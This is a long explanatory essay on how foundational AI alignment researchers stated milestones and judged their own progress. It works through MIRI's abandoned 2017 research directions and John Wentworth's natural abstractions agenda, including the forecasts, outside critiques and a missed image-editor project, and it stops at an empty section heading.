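# How foundational AI alignment researchers set milestones and graded their own progress, 2020–2026

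## Why these researchers grade themselves, and how a self-grade can be checked

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend for them. Most of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, test how it behaves, change something and test again. A smaller part is theoretical, done by researchers who think nobody yet understands what agents and goals are well enough to say what a safe advanced AI would look like. They want that understanding to exist before advanced AI is built.

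A foundational alignment agenda is a multi-year programme of this mostly theoretical work, meant to supply concepts or guarantees for making advanced AI safe. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists several. John Wentworth and David Lorell work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would summarise a physical system in the same way. Vanessa Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs and defines what it means for one to be aligned with the other. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, are trying to formalise what it takes to explain a neural network's behaviour.

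Researchers working on these agendas may go years without producing anything that a user of an AI system would notice. Much of the public record of their progress is therefore what they said they would do and what they later said they had done.

### Why progress is hard to see from outside

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work is measured by a number, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text, and progress means improving that number. Ordinary empirical science is less clear-cut because people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but further experiments keep settling disagreements. Mathematics has no experiments, yet people are fairly good at telling whether a proof is correct. Evaluators of conceptual research can only think and argue, and no later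 result shows who was right. Carlsmith puts work on the nature of agency and on formalising alignment concepts in this last group, and he thinks people have a weak record of judging such work. Experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

Progress on foundational agendas is only partly checkable, because many of their products are theorems. In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy published a paper of regret bounds, which are proven limits on how much worse a learner does than the best policy it could have followed. A competent mathematician can check the proofs, but they do not establish whether the setting resembles any AI that someone will build, or whether the bound brings an aligned AI closer. A correct theorem is therefore good evidence of work done but much weaker evidence of progress on the agenda.

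Some practitioners doubt that experiments are the right way to judge progress. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares the field to the mathematics of computation, where theorists could make progress on important questions without further checks against reality once they had a definition that captured what they wanted to engineer. The comparison is fair once a field has such a definition, but agent foundations is still looking for one, and until it does, outsiders have little evidence of progress except the theorists' own sense that they are getting closer.

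Few outsiders can judge even that. Arb Research estimates that Kosoy's agenda has three full-time staff, that natural abstractions and ARC's explanation work have between one and ten each, and that the everyday work of adjusting existing models' behaviour has over 500. These numbers are rough, as the surveyors say they are not specialists in almost any of the work and spent about two hours on each entry. But even if the numbers were off by a factor of three, very few people would be following the theory closely. Matolcsi is the only person the survey names under "critiques" for either Kosoy's agenda or ARC's.

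The payoff is also far away. In *The Plan* (2021), John Wentworth expected a workable paradigm in about five years, and his median guess for the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, was ten to fifteen years. He also expected most of the effort to go into the theory-practice gap, the work needed to make a theory function on real systems. On that schedule, one would see no applications in the second year whether the theory was sound or hopeless.

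In an established science, peer review would help separate strong work from weak. *An Alignment Journal*, the 2026 announcement of a new journal for alignment research, argues that every field has too little reviewing because reviewers gain so little from it, and that reviewing in alignment is particularly fragmented. The founders' later post on the journal's features and policies criticizes internet forums for too little depth and filtering, and for giving authors no certification that outsiders could interpret. The founders have an interest in criticizing the alternatives to their journal, but the staffing figures also support their view.

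A self-grade, which is a researcher's published judgment of how far their own agenda has met its aims, fills part of this gap. The researcher knows the work better than any reader, but also has the most to lose from a bad grade.

### What researchers commit themselves to

A verdict needs a target, and the targets come in four kinds.

A milestone is a result that researchers said they would reach, ideally by a stated date. In *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that he hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions "demo-ready" in the first half of 2022. This kind of target is the easiest to check, because by July there would either be a demo or not. But he wrote "expect/hope", which leaves it unclear whether he was making a forecast or expressing a hope, and missing a forecast is different from missing a hope.

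A desideratum is a property that a finished theory or method must have to count as a success. Wentworth describes the early work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that pioneered the field, as a search for designs with properties such as values that stay stable when an AI modifies itself, and corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let people correct it. Such lists rarely include dates, and they can list the wrong properties. In his 2022 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth complained that the usual desiderata for corrigibility looked to him like "a grab-bag of tricks" and did not all describe one underlying concept. If so, a theory could satisfy every item without achieving the list's purpose.

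To pass a worst-case test, a method has to work in every case the researchers allow, including cases chosen to break it, so a single counterexample means it fails. Arb Research summarises ARC's current goal as a method that predicts properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, and that is certifiably at least as accurate as sampling (running the network on many inputs and counting the results). A worst-case test makes failure easy to recognise, but it hides partial progress, because a method that breaks on one network in a hundred gets the same mark as one that breaks on all of them.

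Finally, a researcher can state a probability of success. Wentworth gave his plan "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time" (before AGI arrives). This is the hardest kind of target to check, because the outcome may be more than a decade away and a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, which can be assessed by calibration (how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen) or the Brier score (the squared difference between forecast and outcome). In the meantime, a reader can compare the probability with the one the same person gives the next year.

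### Where the verdicts appear and who reads them

Most self-grades of foundational work are posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of these researchers publish, or on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for alignment research. Wentworth writes one around the end of each year. He had hoped to demonstrate the algorithms by the summer, and in his 2022 post he reported that this "basically didn't happen". Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces human social instincts and what AI designers could learn from that, also posts a yearly review. Nobody requires him to, and he says in his 2024 review, *My AGI safety research*, that he seems to have skipped the year before. Such reviews are uncommon, and one reader of Wentworth's 2022 post described annual reflections from someone working full-time on an approach they believe in as "sorely lacking".

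LessWrong also runs an Annual Review of older posts, which began with posts from 2018. Each winter, users reassess posts that are one to two years old, when the initial excitement has had time to fade and flaws have had time to show. A post needs two preliminary votes to enter a four-week discussion and at least one written review to reach the final ballot. LessWrong's operators liken the process to peer review. Authors can also take part, as Alex Turner did in the review of 2019 posts by publishing a rewrite of his own post on why AI agents would tend to seek power. The final vote records how valuable readers found a post, so a post can do well even if a promise made in it goes unfulfilled.

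Research organisations publish verdicts on their own work, often on a team's blog. One example from outside the foundational agendas is a 2025 progress update by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In its title, the team announced negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into readable parts, and its decision to give them lower priority.

A self-grade can be checked against the project's aims, which are mostly stated in funders' programme documents. On its programme page, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks which coarse-grained variables matter in how training shapes a network, and whether theorists can model the process well enough to predict where training will end up from a given configuration. A reader can compare later reports with these questions, but there is no threshold for "well enough", so a grantee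 could claim to have answered them with very little.

The same funders are among the main users of self-grades, or at least have the most obvious need for them. Arb Research lists four backers for Kosoy's agenda, which has about three researchers. The backers include two British public bodies, UK AISI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Probably none of the four has many staff who could check a proof in Kosoy's framework unaided.

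Newcomers choosing what to work on are in a similar position but have more at stake personally, because a year or two spent learning one agenda's mathematics may be of little use on another. Arb Research compiles its survey partly to help them learn their options and what critics have said.

A review can be of practical use to the researcher who writes it. Looking back on 2022, Wentworth concluded that he had accepted far too many conferences and workshops, and he began declining most of them. In his 2025 review, Byrnes describes the year's work as wading through mud and says that, to keep his spirits up, he kept a running list of things he had not known in 2024.

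Critics also use researchers' old promises to judge their progress. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update told him that he did not seem to be making much progress relative to his own stated beliefs about how close he was. The commenter admitted to not having followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024, so Wentworth's earlier statements were the most usable way for them to judge his progress.

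### Five checks

The five checks below are this reference's own. Did the researcher state the aim beforehand? Could the aim fail? Did the researcher return to it in the review? Did they explain the misses? Did a miss change the plan?

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it, and argues that evaluating the process matters more as people get worse at judging the work directly. The checks evaluate the process, so none of them requires an opinion on whether a theorem is deep.

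In an invented example, a researcher announces in January that by the end of June she will have an algorithm that takes a trained image classifier and lists the concepts it uses. In December she posts a review of her year.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Did she state the aim beforehand? | The January post names the algorithm and the June deadline. | The algorithm first comes up in December, as something she had been working towards all year. |
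| Could it fail? | In January she says that the algorithm must find at least eight of ten concepts that a colleague has planted in the classifier. | In January she promises "a better understanding of concepts", which any year's work would deliver. |
| Does she return to it? | She opens the December post with the June promise and reports that the algorithm found three of the ten. | She describes two new theorems and leaves June out. |
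| Does she explain the miss? | She shows that the running time doubles with every added concept, and at which point the program stalled. | She writes that research is unpredictable. |
| Did the miss change the plan? | She sets image classifiers aside, moves to a much smaller network and says what she expects from it. | She repeats the January promise with the year changed. |

Anyone can make most of these checks by comparing the two posts, but telling a real cause from an excuse requires some knowledge of the subject. The check on timing is deliberately harsh. Suppose the researcher says in December that she had privately expected to find only three concepts. She may be telling the truth, but nobody else can verify it, so a target that readers first see alongside the result cannot count as met.

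A good objection to asking for dated milestones is that early theoretical work is exploratory, and a date for a result nobody can yet describe is close to invention. Wentworth's 2025 update describes the search for the next piece of his theory as "wide open, very exploratory", and a made-up deadline would not have made that description more honest. Worse, a researcher who knows that readers will grade her on deadlines may drift towards problems she can finish on time. This objection can be only partly answered. A researcher can set an aim that could fail without giving it a date. For example, she can say in advance that she will drop a proposed definition of "concept" if it gives the wrong answer for some simple system that everybody understands. This takes little effort and gives readers something to check later. If she cannot say even that much, readers cannot check her self-grade and have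 to trust her judgment.

Keeping a plan after missing a milestone is not always a fault. If a researcher was ill in May, or spent the whole spring on one stubborn bug, carrying on is sensible. One unchanged plan is therefore much weaker evidence of a fault than the same promise made three Januaries in a row.

The checks also cannot show whether a researcher is working on the wrong problem. Someone who sets herself an easy target each January and meets it each June will pass every check that applies to her, but a researcher who never rereads her old posts may have a better theory.

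## MIRI's 2017 research directions, which it judged in 2020 to have largely failed

In December 2020 MIRI's leaders announced that the research they had been most excited about since 2017 had largely failed. MIRI had kept most of this work private, so outsiders could not examine it or judge whether the leaders were right to give up on it.

### What MIRI set out to do

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014, a set of mathematical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about. It first announced a separate, more experimental line of work in April 2017, in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). It called this work very preliminary, planned to keep it private until at least late that year, and promised to reassess in the autumn how much effort it deserved. By December it had decided to expand. MIRI (2017) told donors that it wanted about ten new research staff within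 two years, mostly software engineers, and warned that in experimental work most things people try fail.

The fullest public account is *2018 Update* by Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, which describes three themes. The most ambitious was finding a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce errors. Soares thought that a powerful AI trained with gradient descent would be too opaque to align. He wanted an equally general method that was transparent from the start, even if it was slower. The team was also looking for parts of thinking that it could make transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. Finally, it was running software experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computer environment.

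Soares described success as "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, at ten he was confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, but by twenty he had learned the coherent concepts that mathematicians had worked out and was no longer confused. MIRI hoped to develop such concepts for alignment and pass them on to AI developers before anyone built AGI. Soares considered this "very possible".

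He gave no dates and named no result that the new work had to produce. He wrote that MIRI's researchers had ideas about which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but he did not list them. For now, he said, readers would have to rely mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. The closest he came to a forecast was saying that nobody on the team expected the research to die out soon.

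Each year MIRI predicted its progress in several areas of its public research on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and later graded itself on the same scale. According to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Soares predicted a 3 for decision theory in 2017, and MIRI graded it 3. He predicted a 1 for work on building capable agents that people can trust with a task, and MIRI graded it 4. MIRI pointed out that merging some older categories had made its 2016 forecasts look more accurate than they were. The grades were subjective, but a sceptic could read the published results and argue for a different number. The forecasts excluded any research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon, so they gave readers no way to track that work.

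### Why MIRI kept the work private

In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

One reason was the risk of helping others to build dangerous AI. Soares illustrated this by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing an alignment idea like it would do no harm. Probability theory, however, was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning. If MIRI's concepts turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing them might bring AGI closer before anyone knew how to align it. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind an idea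 would be.

He also believed secrecy helped people think. He and his colleagues had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders would take time, and he doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which were far less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.

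Soares said he expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get scientific feedback and raise money, but he still predicted a significant net speed-up. Nobody can test that prediction, because no comparable group did the same research in public. Any speed-up was not enough, though, and two years later the leaders gave up partly because they thought the work was going too slowly.

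Readers discussed the policy on LessWrong under *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Bensinger's post linking to the update. One said the point about thinking freely matched his experience of biosecurity, where researchers avoid discussing some defences publicly in case doing so gives attackers ideas. Another objected that future alignment researchers prepare by reading MIRI's work, and suggested posting rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. A third, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, expected to be frustrated at duplicating insights MIRI already had. A fourth argued for several independent safety teams, because they would be unlikely to all miss the same fatal flaw. Secrecy makes this safeguard weaker because teams cannot check work they have not seen.

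The policy may also have reduced donations to MIRI. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports donations of about $601,000 against a target of $1 million. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or could not evaluate its work without more published research. MIRI listed this among several possible causes of the shortfall, including a fall in cryptocurrency prices and changes to US tax law, but did not know how much each had contributed.

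MIRI's research would have been hard to evaluate even if MIRI had published everything. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, before the policy existed. It later wrote that it had held back from a larger grant partly because it had trouble judging the technical quality of the research. That account appears in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), which announced a further $3.75 million over three years. Since a large funder struggled to judge research it could read, ordinary donors had little chance of judging unpublished work.

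### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In December 2019, Soares told MIRI's donors that progress on the new directions had been slower than expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress" because he felt less confused each week than the week before (MIRI, 2019). By progress he meant things like discovering that one branch of mathematics suited three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed at how much time had gone into sorting out his own thinking, but expected exciting results "reasonably soon". By then MIRI had added eight of the roughly ten researchers it wanted, with a ninth due in February, and it planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

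A year later, MIRI published its assessment in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), a post by its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, that quoted Soares at length. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had "sufficient hope" in it to keep it as their main work. Both men were grading their own ideas, since the new directions had grown out of proposals by them and their colleague Benya Fallenstein.

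Soares's only stated reason for judging that the research had largely failed was that it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. He did not report a failed experiment or a proof that the approach could not work. He argued that researchers do better to drop work that is too slow to succeed before AGI arrives and try something else. He was unsure whether the research had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong.

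MIRI continued some of the work. Some staff left because they were particularly suited to the research MIRI was moving away from. Others tried to rescue that research, and a third group turned to different experiments. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, preferring to make its case to donors once it had firmer plans. The 2017 directions had been its largest focus for several years, during which its annual spending rose from roughly $1.9 million to more than $7.4 million, so they had probably cost several million dollars.

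MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), published nine days later, was milder. It reported "less concrete progress than we expected" and said that MIRI was scaling the work back, but it did not say that the project's leaders had largely lost hope in it.

### From research to policy

MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, while supporting the 2017 programmes on a smaller scale. In January 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, repeated the 2020 verdict and set out a new strategy in which policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The new strategy nearly reversed MIRI's position in 2018, when Soares wrote that it aimed only at research progress and that its comparative advantage did not lie in outreach.

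The failed project was only part of the reason for MIRI's change of strategy. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Policymakers and the public had also been more receptive to warnings about extinction than the institute had predicted. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more research to support regulation. Several readers who commented on the strategy in MIRI (2024) welcomed the change and praised its humility, but one predicted that the institute would achieve little in politics while discouraging other people from technical research.

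By December 2024 MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It still supported some alignment work, but "much less than before", according to a member of its communications team replying to a post by Roko (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum. The staff member also mentioned a new team working on technical questions in AI governance.

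### How the verdict fares on the five checks

MIRI returned to its earlier aims in Bourgon's 2020 post, which quoted the three themes from 2018 and the "steady progress" of 2019 before judging that the research had largely failed, so readers could see what had changed. The failure also changed the plan for both leaders and staff.

MIRI partly met the standard of stating its aim beforehand. It published the themes two years before the verdict, though well over a year after the work began. But outsiders could hardly have seen the aim fail. A reader in 2019 had no specific result to look for and no date by which to expect one, only Soares's report that he felt less confused each week. A year later he had lost hope. Perhaps the feeling was a poor guide to progress, or perhaps the progress was real but too slow to matter. Either way, donors could not tell from his report how close the project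 was to being abandoned.

Soares's explanation of the failure is honest but of little use to anyone else, because it does not establish whether MIRI carried out a good idea badly, in which case another team might succeed with it, or whether the theory was wrong, in which case researchers with similar theories should worry. Soares was right not to invent an answer. If MIRI had published the work, however, other people could have kept looking for one. Outsiders can propose general explanations for MIRI's slow progress, as John Wentworth has done, but they cannot test them against the unpublished research.

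The admission is believable because MIRI had raised money and hired staff on the strength of this work, and announcing its failure was likely to make both harder. But it shows only that two well-informed people had lost hope. They may have been too harsh, since someone who expected AGI later might have continued despite the same slow progress. The failure is also weak evidence for MIRI's later view that nobody will solve alignment in time. It would be strong evidence only if the work failed because the subject is difficult, and Soares did not know whether that was the reason. In 2024 MIRI based its case on slow progress across the whole field, which outsiders can at least partly examine.

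MIRI could have made its grade easier to check while keeping its results secret. In 2018 it could have given a trusted outsider its private list of the feats that would indicate progress, with rough dates, and let that person announce each year how many it had achieved, without revealing anything about the methods. The outsider would have needed access to the work and enough mathematics to recognise each feat, and Open Philanthropy's experience suggests that such people are hard to find. Still, checking results against a list agreed in advance is much easier than judging a research programme's quality.

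## Wentworth's yearly plan for natural abstractions

John Wentworth thought MIRI had made slow progress because it asked the wrong questions. In *The Plan* (December 2021), he argued that MIRI had mostly tried to design an AI with particular safe properties, when it would have been more useful to understand agents in general, including bacteria, cats and markets. For example, MIRI modelled "tiling agents", which make copies of themselves, as formal systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth saw them as a first model of evolution, and thought a theorist could add small copying errors and compare the results with real organisms. He expected a general theory to be easier to find than a narrow one because biology, economics and machine learning supply plenty of data to check it against.

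He also said how soon he expected to succeed, and his yearly reviews make his agenda far easier to follow than MIRI's private research. But in the later reviews he revisited only some of his original forecasts, and in 2025 he revisited none.

### What makes an abstraction natural

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan use a computer as an example. An engineer could in principle describe a running chip by the motion of every electron, but the voltages at certain points predict its behaviour almost as well. For most purposes she can ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as a logical circuit.

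Wentworth's standard case of a natural abstraction is an ideal gas, a simplified gas of particles bouncing in a box. Suppose an observer measures the particles to predict their motion. The measurements are imperfect, and each collision multiplies the error in the observer's knowledge of the velocities. The error grows exponentially, so the measurements soon become useless, except for those of a few quantities that collisions cannot change, such as the total energy, the number of particles and the size of the box. The observer's best prediction is then the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each velocity from those few quantities. The 2025 update to *The Plan* points out that this is equally true for a human, an alien and a superintelligence. Energy is a natural abstraction because the physics of the gas limits every observer to the same summary.

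The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea to the rest of the world. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, using Wentworth's wording, divides it into two claims: the information about a system that matters far away from it is much simpler than the system itself, and many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same simple summaries. If that holds for trees, people and human values, an AI will have concepts that match ours, and researchers might be able to find them inside its network. Wentworth's preferred way of using them, set out in the 2023 version of *The Plan*, is to "retarget the search" by finding a good goal among the AI's own concepts and rewriting its internals so that the AI pursues it.

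The evidence for the second part is mixed. Jenner and colleagues note that people often learn a new concept from one or two examples, and that researchers have found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. But Chan and other researchers had found that networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a mathematical task. Wentworth's agenda also depends on natural abstractions forming a roughly discrete set. A mind that thinks about a rotating gear could track its speed and its temperature, or some weighted mixture of the two. If every mixture served equally well, two minds would rarely settle on the same one.

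### Natural latents and the bent coin

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell formalized the idea as natural latents. A latent is a variable that an observer infers but does not see directly. It is natural if it meets two conditions, redundancy and mediation. Redundancy means that an observer can recover the latent from many separate parts of the system. Mediation means that the latent accounts for all the dependence between those parts, so an observer who knows it learns nothing more about one part by looking at another.

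Suppose nobody knows how often a bent coin lands heads. Anna flips it 1,000 times, and Ben then flips it another 1,000 times. If Anna gets 700 heads she can put the coin's bias at about 70%, and an estimate from that many flips will be within three percentage points of the truth more than nine times in ten. Ben can make an equally good estimate from his own flips, so the bias is redundant. It also mediates. Before anyone knows the bias, Anna's 700 heads are a good reason to expect about 700 from Ben, but someone who already knows that the bias is 70% gains nothing from hearing her result. In symbols,

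P(Anna's flips, Ben's flips | bias) = P(Anna's flips | bias) × P(Ben's flips | bias).

Other summaries of the coin meet only one of the two conditions. Anyone can usually tell from either batch whether the coin favours heads, but knowing this does not mediate between the batches. Coins with biases of 60% and 90% both favour heads, so Anna's count would still help to predict Ben's. Anna's complete list of flips does mediate, because her batch contains nothing beyond the list, but nobody could reconstruct that list from Ben's batch.

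A variable that meets both conditions can be worked out from any other variable that makes the two batches independent. Suppose an alien summarises the flips with such a variable. Given the alien's variable, the bias as read from Anna's flips must be independent of the bias as read from Ben's. Yet the two readings always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. The alien's variable therefore fixes the bias, whatever else it contains. Wentworth cares about natural latents because they give a reason to expect different minds to share a concept, without any assumption about how those minds work.

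In the coin example, the guarantee is approximate because each batch gives only an estimate of the bias. With ten flips per batch, the estimate for a coin with a 70% bias would be wrong by 15 points or more about three times in ten. The mathematics therefore has to allow for approximation to apply to real objects. The coin is also an easy case because its bias is a single number that everybody knows to look for. Finding the equivalent variable for trees, starting from raw physics or pixels, is much harder.

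### The forecasts

Wentworth started with abstraction because many other questions depend on it. For example, establishing whether an AI has a concept of human values requires a way to detect concepts. He imagined an instrument, like a thermometer for abstractions, that would measure them in any system and present them in a standard form. After that, he planned to prove "selection theorems", which would explain why evolution and training tend to produce certain internal structures, such as separate modules.

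| Forecast | Published | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions are ready to demonstrate | December 2021 | End of June 2022 |
| Alignment research has a workable paradigm | December 2021 | About December 2026 |
| The plan works before AGI arrives, with a probability above 50% | December 2021 | 2031 to 2036, on his median date for AGI |
| Core concepts take three years, and putting them into practice takes another five | End of 2022 | About the end of 2024 and of 2029 |
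| The field converges on decoding the internal language of networks, with a probability of 40% | End of 2022 | Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024 |

Wentworth defined a paradigm as researchers knowing which questions to ask and having the tools to answer them. He estimated five years by eyeballing the current rate of progress. He was more confident that he would have a paradigm himself than that other people would adopt it. One of the ways he thought it might arise was through a tool that efficiently extracts all the natural abstractions from a simulated environment or a trained network, so that someone could measure whether the network has learned the concept of a tree.

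Wentworth made the eight-year estimate in 2021 but first disclosed it in the 2022 update to *The Plan*. He explained that eight years was a simple projection from his gut feeling about the pace of the work, whereas "better than 50/50" already allowed for the bad surprises most projects meet. He wrote that progress in 2022 had matched the eight-year estimate or slightly beaten it. Readers could not check this because he had not published the estimate at the start of the year, but they could fairly use it to judge his later work.

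### The missed algorithms

The algorithms were due first. Wentworth said he missed that deadline mainly because he spent less time than he expected on both theory and practice. Besides attending the conferences he regretted, he had spent much of the year training new researchers and writing introductory arguments about alignment strategies that lacked a good standard source.

Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade each tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and form patterns that people easily recognise as moving objects. Wentworth said these attempts "basically did not work". He also computed a local version of natural abstractions in an image-generating network, which he said went "quite well". He had not written up either experiment, so readers had only his assessment of the results.

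Two years later, a reader asked about the image experiment, and Wentworth explained that it had used a small network trained on handwritten digits. He had counted it a success if he could move anything in the picture in any natural way. A larger project in 2024 got results about as good, but he considered it a failure because by then he wanted to do things like move one person's head. Both verdicts may have been sincere, but his standard had risen a great deal between them, and readers of the 2022 update could not have known how low it had been.

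His overall grade for 2022 was "Pretty well!" He missed the only result due that year, but he was slightly more optimistic than the year before because the theory had moved considerably faster than he expected. He admitted that fast theory and slow practice were a possible "red flag", since a theory that was losing touch with reality would show the same pattern, but he thought the difference was too small to worry about yet. When a reader raised this in December 2024, he replied that crossing the theory-practice gap had been about as hard as he expected. That answer is hard to assess because he had never said how much progress he expected by then.

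Wentworth changed his plan in 2022. He had originally wanted an AI to learn human values in full. Then Eliezer Yudkowsky persuaded him that stating corrigibility mathematically raises some of the same problems as stating human values, and he began to take corrigibility more seriously as a target for the first very capable systems. His daily work stayed the same because abstraction seemed necessary for either target. He later explained that he looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems that block many different plans, instead of trying to make one plan succeed. This method is sensible when the future is so uncertain, but it makes the agenda hard to refute, because if one plan built on abstraction fails, many others remain. Wentworth has not said what would persuade him that abstraction was the wrong place to start.

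### What two outside reviews found

In March 2023 Jenner and colleagues published a long review of the agenda. They had confirmed their understanding with Wentworth in person, and they fully proved several results that he had only sketched. They also found serious gaps. His theorems described systems with infinitely many parts, but real systems are finite. The theorems covered what information an abstraction contains but not how a mind would encode it. Some of his central claims lacked mathematical support, and nobody had run a major empirical test almost two years after he announced a project to test the hypothesis.

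Wentworth accepted much of this. He said he had been overexcited when he made one of the unsupported claims, and that he had already spent a couple of months on finite systems. The reviewers replied that his posts had given them the impression that most of the theory was finished, but that most of the work was probably in finite systems. He conceded that the finite case had "turned out to be more difficult than I expected".

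Wentworth and the reviewers disagreed about precision and experiments. Wentworth said he was trying to find the right ideas quickly, and that academics waste effort on making their work easy to defend. He ran experiments when they would teach him something, and cared little whether the results would convince anyone else. The reviewers agreed that academics put too much effort into defending their work, but thought that more precision would help him reach true results sooner. Wentworth's approach makes his self-grades hard for readers to check, because he chose not to spend time on the evidence they would need.

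Nate Soares published a shorter, blunter review soon afterwards. He was sympathetic, having hoped for a similar theory himself at MIRI, and he had questioned Wentworth for most of a journey of about 36 hours. He concluded that Wentworth had good intuitions but regularly claimed more than his mathematics supported.

Soares criticized, among other things, a theorem about repeatedly replacing parts of a system, one at a time, with random alternatives that fit all the other parts. Any information that survives this process must also be stored elsewhere in the system. Wentworth had sketched a proof that, in a system with infinitely many parts, the surviving information accounts for all the dependence between any one feature of the system and parts sufficiently far away. Soares found a case in which the result for the infinite system differed from the one that larger and larger finite systems approached.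 He therefore could learn nothing from the theorem about a concept such as "window", because the world has only finitely many windows. He called this flaw fatal to the result as it stood, though he thought someone could plausibly repair it.

Soares also questioned Wentworth's use of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from statistics. The theorem applies when a short summary captures everything that a large amount of data reveals about an unknown quantity, as the number of heads does for a coin's bias. It shows what general form the probabilities must then take. But the theorem assumes that short summaries exist, and Soares wanted to know why the world so often permits them. Wentworth agreed that this was a "great big gap" he had not been paying enough attention to.

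Soares also found a mistake in Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. Wentworth had based the claim on the fact that a market will pass up a guaranteed gain. For example, a trader offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The trader then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses, although taking both deals would have left each of them $2 better off. Soares pointed out that two capable people would agree to take both, or settle beforehand how to share the proceeds. According to Soares, Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation.

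In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that natural latents do not need infinite systems, cope well with approximation and work with any probabilistic model. The coin example now needs only two batches of flips. This is the strongest evidence of progress in all his own reviews, because critics had independently described the defect in public before he announced the repair. The critics' reviews may not have caused the repair, since he was already working on the problem when they appeared. The encoding problem has lasted longer. Wentworth told the reviewers in 2023 that it would probably be his main work in the near future, and in December 2025 he still listed it among the next obstacles.

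### The image editor

Once the theory was in better shape, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to apply it in an image editor built around Stable Diffusion, a network that generates pictures. Other people had built editors that changed values inside such a network. Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better, so that changing one would change a person or object in the picture in a way that made sense to the user. A working product would also bring in users, and their reactions would show how well the theory's concepts matched their own.

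Wentworth and Lorell called their approach a "speedrun" because they tried the easiest and crudest method at every step. They did not think it likely to succeed, but expected to learn something useful if it failed. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from it. In December 2024, Wentworth wrote that he and Lorell now considered the project "a pretty major mistake".

He had announced the work a year earlier and said that it might lead to a product. He then reported, without being pressed, that it had failed and had taken a third of a year. Few researchers write so frankly about a project that took so long. He doesn't explain why the edits failed, however. The network may not contain natural latents that match human concepts, or it may contain them but the crude methods could not find them. Only the first explanation would count much against the theory. He complained that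 he and Lorell got little useful feedback, which suggests that they could not tell which explanation was right.

Wentworth and Lorell then returned to theory for several months. They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluids, hoping eventually to build a simulator that automatically identifies which large-scale quantities to track. This goal is unusually easy to check, because anyone could compare the simulator's accuracy and how much computation it needs with those of existing programs. Wentworth said an ideal version would make today's simulators completely obsolete. By the end of 2024, the work had produced nothing notable. He and Lorell had begun another project with an image generator and might write about it later, but he did not report on it in the 2025 update.

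### The paradigm that did not arrive

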